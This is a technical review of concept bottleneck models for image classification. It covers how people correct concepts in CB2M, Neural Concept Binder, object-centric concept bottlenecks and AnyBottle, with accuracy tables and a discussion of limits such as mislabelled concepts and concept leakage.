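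Even final values may be wrong. Bogani and colleagues found that people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones on the sparrows, and 22% and 9% on the emails. Right values usually far outnumber wrong ones, so even these lower rates can produce many mistaken changes. If the model got one of its six concepts wrong on every item, people would change about 33 wrong values and 25 right ones in 100 sparrow photographs, and about 22 and 45 in 100 emails. CB2M would repeat each mistaken change on every similar item.

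Some of the needless changes to emails probably reflect differences of opinion. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% for the sparrows but only 74% for the emails. Reusing corrections is therefore safer for visible features than for matters of judgement.

Low participation is a reason to use a memory, since a memory lets the corrections of a few active users help everyone else. It also gives those few users more influence. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could add wrong interventions and so harm later answers, but they respond that people can inspect the memory, which may help limit the damage.

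That reply is only partly convincing. CB2M stores an encoding, which is a list of numbers, and nobody can tell from it whether "webbed feet" was true of the original photograph. The memory would have to keep the image too, and someone would have to review the entries. Steinmann and colleagues say that a large memory becomes harder to interpret, and suggest merging similar entries into prototypes.

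Knab and colleagues add that the few existing user studies of CBMs often test whether concept names make sense to people, not whether people can use the concepts to make decisions or find faults. They list how to balance automation with user control as an open question. CB2M currently either copies a stored correction without asking the person or flags an image and leaves all the work to them. It could instead show the stored correction and let the person accept or reject it, but Steinmann and colleagues did not test this.

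## Concepts for single objects and smaller sets of concepts

A CB2M correction applies to one list of concepts for the whole image, which works for a photograph of a single bird. But if a photograph shows a crow beside a cormorant, "webbed feet" has one value for both birds. If the model wrongly reads the crow's feet as webbed, a person cannot correct the error, because setting the value to 0 would also mark the cormorant's feet as not webbed. In later work, Stammer and his coauthors computed concepts for each object separately, and then looked for ways to reduce the number of concepts needed.

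### Editing what a concept means

*Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Wüst and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model, NCB, that finds object-level concepts in unlabelled images. The images are computer-generated scenes like those in CLEVR-Hans. NCB works in four steps:

1. A network divides the encoding of an image into slots, one per object, and each slot into blocks. It learns by reconstructing the image, and each block comes to represent mostly one property, such as shape or colour.
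2. A clustering program groups similar encodings within each block. Each group becomes a concept with a label such as A3, where the letter stands for the block and the number for the group.
3. NCB stores an average encoding and some typical examples for each group.
4. For a new object, NCB finds the nearest stored encoding in each block and assigns the object that encoding's concept.

The lookup resembles the one in CB2M, but here the stored entries define the concepts instead of recording mistakes. This lookup also has no distance threshold, so every object gets the nearest concept, however far away it is.

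Since the program doesn't name the groups it finds, a person first has to work out what A3 means. To help with this, NCB can show examples of a concept, show examples of two concepts for comparison, redraw an object with one concept swapped for another, or list the concepts with the most similar encodings. The person can then merge two concepts, delete one, or add new encodings.

An edit affects every later image because all new objects go through the same lookup. In one trained model, two concepts both stood for purple. Merging them gives every purple object the same concept, so nobody has to correct the objects one by one. But if someone deletes a useful concept, every object that would have received it gets the next nearest one instead. A bad correction in CB2M, by contrast, affects only images within t_d of the stored mistake.

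Stammer and colleagues tested such edits on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. A simple classifier learns from a few example pictures which objects stand for which digit, and an ordinary Sudoku program then solves the puzzle. One misread picture among the 51 filled cells can make a puzzle unsolvable. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved without edits, after edits by the language model GPT-4, and after edits by a simulated person.

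| Properties that identify a digit | Examples per digit | No edits | GPT-4 | Simulated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, colour | 1 | 6.1 | 34.6 | 54.4 |
| Shape, colour | 10 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 70.1 |
| Shape, colour, size, material | 1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Shape, colour, size, material | 10 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 49.0 |

The simulated person's edits helped in every case. GPT-4's edits helped when there were few examples, but with ten examples and four properties they lowered the score by 10 points. GPT-4 had described the objects inconsistently and so deleted informative concepts. All these figures are averages over three trained models, with a standard deviation above 20 points in eight of the twelve cases.

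The simulated person is also a poor stand-in for a real one. The main text describes both reviewers as judging example pictures, but according to the appendix, the "human" edits came from a decision tree trained on the true properties of the objects. The simulation deleted the concepts that were unimportant in the tree and never merged any. It therefore shows that deleting uninformative concepts helps, but not that people can recognise them.

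Another test used a one-object version of CLEVR-Hans, where grey is the confounder. A classifier trained on NCB's concepts got 99.2% right on images with the confounder and 79.3% on images without it. Setting all concepts for grey to zero and retraining the classifier reduced the problem more than the explanation penalty from Stammer's 2020 work did. However, Stammer and colleagues tried this on only one model.

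### From synthetic scenes to photographs

NCB depends on a network that can separate objects cleanly, and Stammer and colleagues list more complex images as a next step. In *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), Steinmann, Stammer and two coauthors use existing models for this instead. Their method, OCB, handles a photograph as follows:

1. A detector proposes boxes around objects and gives each a certainty score.
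2. OCB filters the boxes. With the detector Mask R-CNN, it drops boxes that cover less than 1% or more than 85% of the image, and those with a certainty below 0.2. It then compares overlapping boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the result is above 0.5, OCB keeps only the more certain box. Of the remaining boxes, it keeps the k most certain.
3. OCB crops the image to each box and enlarges the crop. A concept model then produces one list of concept values for the whole image and one for each crop. If there are fewer than k boxes, lists of zeros fill the empty places.
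4. OCB combines the lists.
5. A linear predictor f computes the answer from the result.

The concept model is SpLiCE, which builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. SpLiCE represents CLIP's encoding of an image as a weighted mix of a few words from a large general vocabulary. Training changes only f, so nobody has to label concepts or draw boxes for a new task.

### Correcting one of two pelicans

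OCB can combine the lists by taking the maximum of each concept's values, adding the values up, counting those that are not zero, using both the sum and the count, or placing the lists end to end (concatenation). The choice determines what effect a correction to one object can have.

The paper includes a photograph of two pelicans. The list for the whole image contains "pelican" once, while the crops show that there are two birds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "pelican" has a value of 0.6 for the whole image and 0.8 for the first bird, but the concept model misses the second bird and gives it 0. A person then corrects the second bird's value to 0.7.

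| Method | "Pelican" before | "Pelican" after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Count | 2 | 3 |
| Concatenation | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 |

With the maximum, the correction changes nothing because the first bird already has a higher value. Removing a false concept is also awkward because the person has to lower its value in every list where it appears, including the one for the whole image. The correction does change the count, but the count includes the whole image, so two pelicans give 3.

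Only concatenation keeps the birds separate in the list passed to f. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the other methods may lose the link between a concept and its object. A person who sees only the sum of 1.4 cannot tell which bird the model missed. According to the project page for *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, however, concepts can be traced back to their objects. With the other methods, this is possible only if the program also keeps the original separate lists.

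If it does keep them, the sum suits corrections well. Because f is linear, each object adds separately to the score for an answer. If the weight of "pelican" is 2, a correction that raises the value for either bird by 0.7 adds 1.4 to the score. With concatenation, f learns a separate weight for each place in the list, and objects are ordered by the detector's certainty. The same bird may come first in one photograph and second in the next, so the same correction can have different effects. A memory like CB2M would also have to match crop to crop, or it might apply a correction for one pelican to whatever object came second in the next photograph.

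The illustration also does not show how a person would choose 0.7. SpLiCE's values are weights in a mix of words, not probabilities, so a value of 1 does not simply mean "present".

### Accuracy gains from objects

Steinmann and colleagues compared OCB with a plain CBM that uses SpLiCE on the whole image. To check that OCB's advantage was not just due to having more non-zero concept values, they also tested a CBM with about as many ("equal capacity"). SAM, the other detector in the table, is a general-purpose model that can outline objects of any kind.

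| Task | Plain CBM | Equal capacity | OCB, SAM | OCB, Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOLogic | 58.8 | 60.0 | 62.4 | 68.8 |
| SUN397 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| COCO categories | 59.2 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| COCO broad categories | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| PASCAL-VOC | 82.4 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 85.8 |

The first two rows show accuracy in percent. In the other rows, the model has to name every kind of object in the image, and the score is mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images with a given kind of object above images without it. The gain is smallest on SUN397, a collection of scenes such as deserts and mountains, where separate objects matter less.

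The gain is largest on COCOLogic, a test that Steinmann and colleagues built from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Each of its ten classes has a logical rule, and every image satisfies exactly one rule. An image with a couch or chair belongs to "occupied interior" if it also contains at least one person, and to "empty seat" if it doesn't.

Much of this gain depends on the detector. OCB beat the equal-capacity CBM by 8.8 points with Mask R-CNN, but by only 2.4 points with SAM. Mask R-CNN had been trained to find COCO's objects, and COCO's object labels also define the COCOLogic classes.

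Using more than three objects made OCB less accurate on COCOLogic. With the sum, accuracy fell from 68.8% with three objects to 66.9% with five and 65.4% with seven. Steinmann and colleagues explain that the rules depend on a few key objects and that several rules exclude certain categories, so a faulty extra box can change the answer. For example, if the concept model labels a coat on a chair as a person, the predicted class changes from empty seat to occupied interior. On the ordinary COCO categories, adding boxes improved accuracy up to ten, the most they tried.

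Concatenation, the only method that keeps objects separate for f, reached 66.3% with three objects and 60.2% with ten. Steinmann and colleagues attribute its lower scores to the longer list, which makes f harder to train.

Where COCOLogic's rules involve counting, they count categories rather than individual objects, so the dataset does not test whether OCB can tell one pelican from two. "Pair of pets", for instance, requires exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird, however many animals there are.

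The OCB paper reports no experiment with interventions on concepts, either for one object or for a whole image. OCB makes it possible to correct concepts for individual objects, but the paper gives no evidence that such corrections improve answers or generalise to other images. COCO's labels would allow a first test, in which a program corrects "person" in a single crop and checks whether the answer improves.

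### Choosing fewer concepts

OCB also gives a person more to check, since three objects mean four lists instead of one. Knab and colleagues say that a concept set must be sufficient for the task yet small enough for people to inspect. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) aims to meet both requirements by starting with thousands of concepts and keeping only those the task needs.

For images, AnyBottle's initial pool has 8,192 concepts from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rebuild an encoding from a few active entries in a long list, and many of those entries come to represent recognisable patterns. AnyBottle also trains a teacher, a small black-box network that predicts the answer directly from the encoding. It then builds a concept model step by step:

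1. It calculates how well the concepts chosen so far can reproduce the teacher's outputs. The part they cannot reproduce is the residual.
2. It takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and looks for regions that influence the teacher's answer but not the concept model's.
3. It makes a shortlist of concepts that are active in those regions.
4. It adds the concept whose activity best matches the residual, retrains the concept model and repeats.

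The score for a candidate concept j is

s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖,

where c_j lists the concept's activity on each image and R is the residual. Suppose there are three images and one output, and the residual is (0, 0, 2), so only the third image needs explaining (invented numbers). A concept with activity (0, 0, 1) scores 2, while one with activity (1, 1, 1) scores 2/√3, or about 1.15. The first wins because it is active only where the concept model falls short. In one real run, AnyBottle added a concept for toothed chains that improved recognition of chainsaws.

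The process stops when the concept model is about as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves. The table's last column gives the number of concepts AnyBottle needs if each can only be present or absent. The other figures are for graded values, the default.

| Images | Classes | Concepts | Accuracy compared with teacher | Yes-or-no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (varied objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 points | 90 |
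| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 89 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 79 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 141 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 335 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 465 |

On five of the six datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear model on the full pool, even counting only the pool's concepts that were active on the test images. On the sixth, the skin lesion dataset, it used about half as many as the linear model by the same count.

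A single image may need even fewer concepts. AnyBottle trains f to predict from the first few concepts alone, and can stop adding concepts once the model is confident enough. It needed two concepts to recognise one photograph of a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear. This leaves a person fewer concepts to check on easy images. But a model that is confidently wrong would also stop early, and the person might never see the concepts that would reveal the mistake.

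### Checking a few dozen names

Stammer and colleagues argue that people can check a few dozen concept names but not thousands. This is convincing for the everyday objects and the dog breeds, but much less so for the skin lesions, where a person would have to check 447 names and a wrong one could matter most. Yes-or-no concepts would be easier to correct than graded ones, but they make every list longer.

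A program proposes the names by running experiments, such as editing an image and measuring whether the concept's activity changes. These names can still be wrong. In Imagenette, the program named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although the concept was also active on what looked like chainsaw handles. A person who saw "fuel nozzle" listed for a photograph of a chainsaw would probably set the concept to 0. If f was using that concept as evidence for a chainsaw, this correction could make a correct prediction wrong.

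Correct names would not guarantee sound reasoning either. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that AnyBottle selects concepts to match the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the concept model copies it. They expect a small set to make shortcuts easier to notice, but they did not test this. They also did not test human correction in the main experiments or the appendix. According to the impact statement, the work involved no human subjects, and they list checking the names as future work.

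### Corrections to pretrained concepts

OCB and AnyBottle avoid the work of labelling concepts by relying on pretrained networks, but they inherit those networks' faults. Steinmann and colleagues found that cropping sometimes leads to noisy concepts, especially for small objects. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) cites Debole and others, who found in tests that CBMs that learned their concepts from vision-language models, such as CLIP, could have substantially worse concepts than ordinary CBMs.

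Without concept labels, independent training is also impossible, so true values may cause errors in f's predictions. In *Measuring What Matters*, for example, a CBM with concepts labelled by CLIP told two types of robot apart with 71.9% accuracy. Replacing every uncertain concept with its true value cut this to 53.6%, close to guessing.

To find the cause, the researchers converted the model's graded values to yes-or-no answers at a cut-off of 0.5, without correcting any of them. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount, so they concluded that the cause was concept leakage. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, including Stammer, also warn in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that recent CBMs can bypass their concepts entirely.

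Nobody has run this check on OCB or AnyBottle. Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage in AnyBottle is limited because each concept is a single non-negative number, and that yes-or-no concepts can reduce it further. But the CBM in the robot test also used single numbers, so using them is not enough to make corrections safe.

Selecting concepts can also leave out one that the task needs. In another robot test, the concept set covered only six of the ten foot shapes. Even after every concept in the set was corrected, the CBM was right on 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the others. AnyBottle could have the same problem with images unlike those it used to select its concepts, and it cannot add a concept missing from its initial pool.
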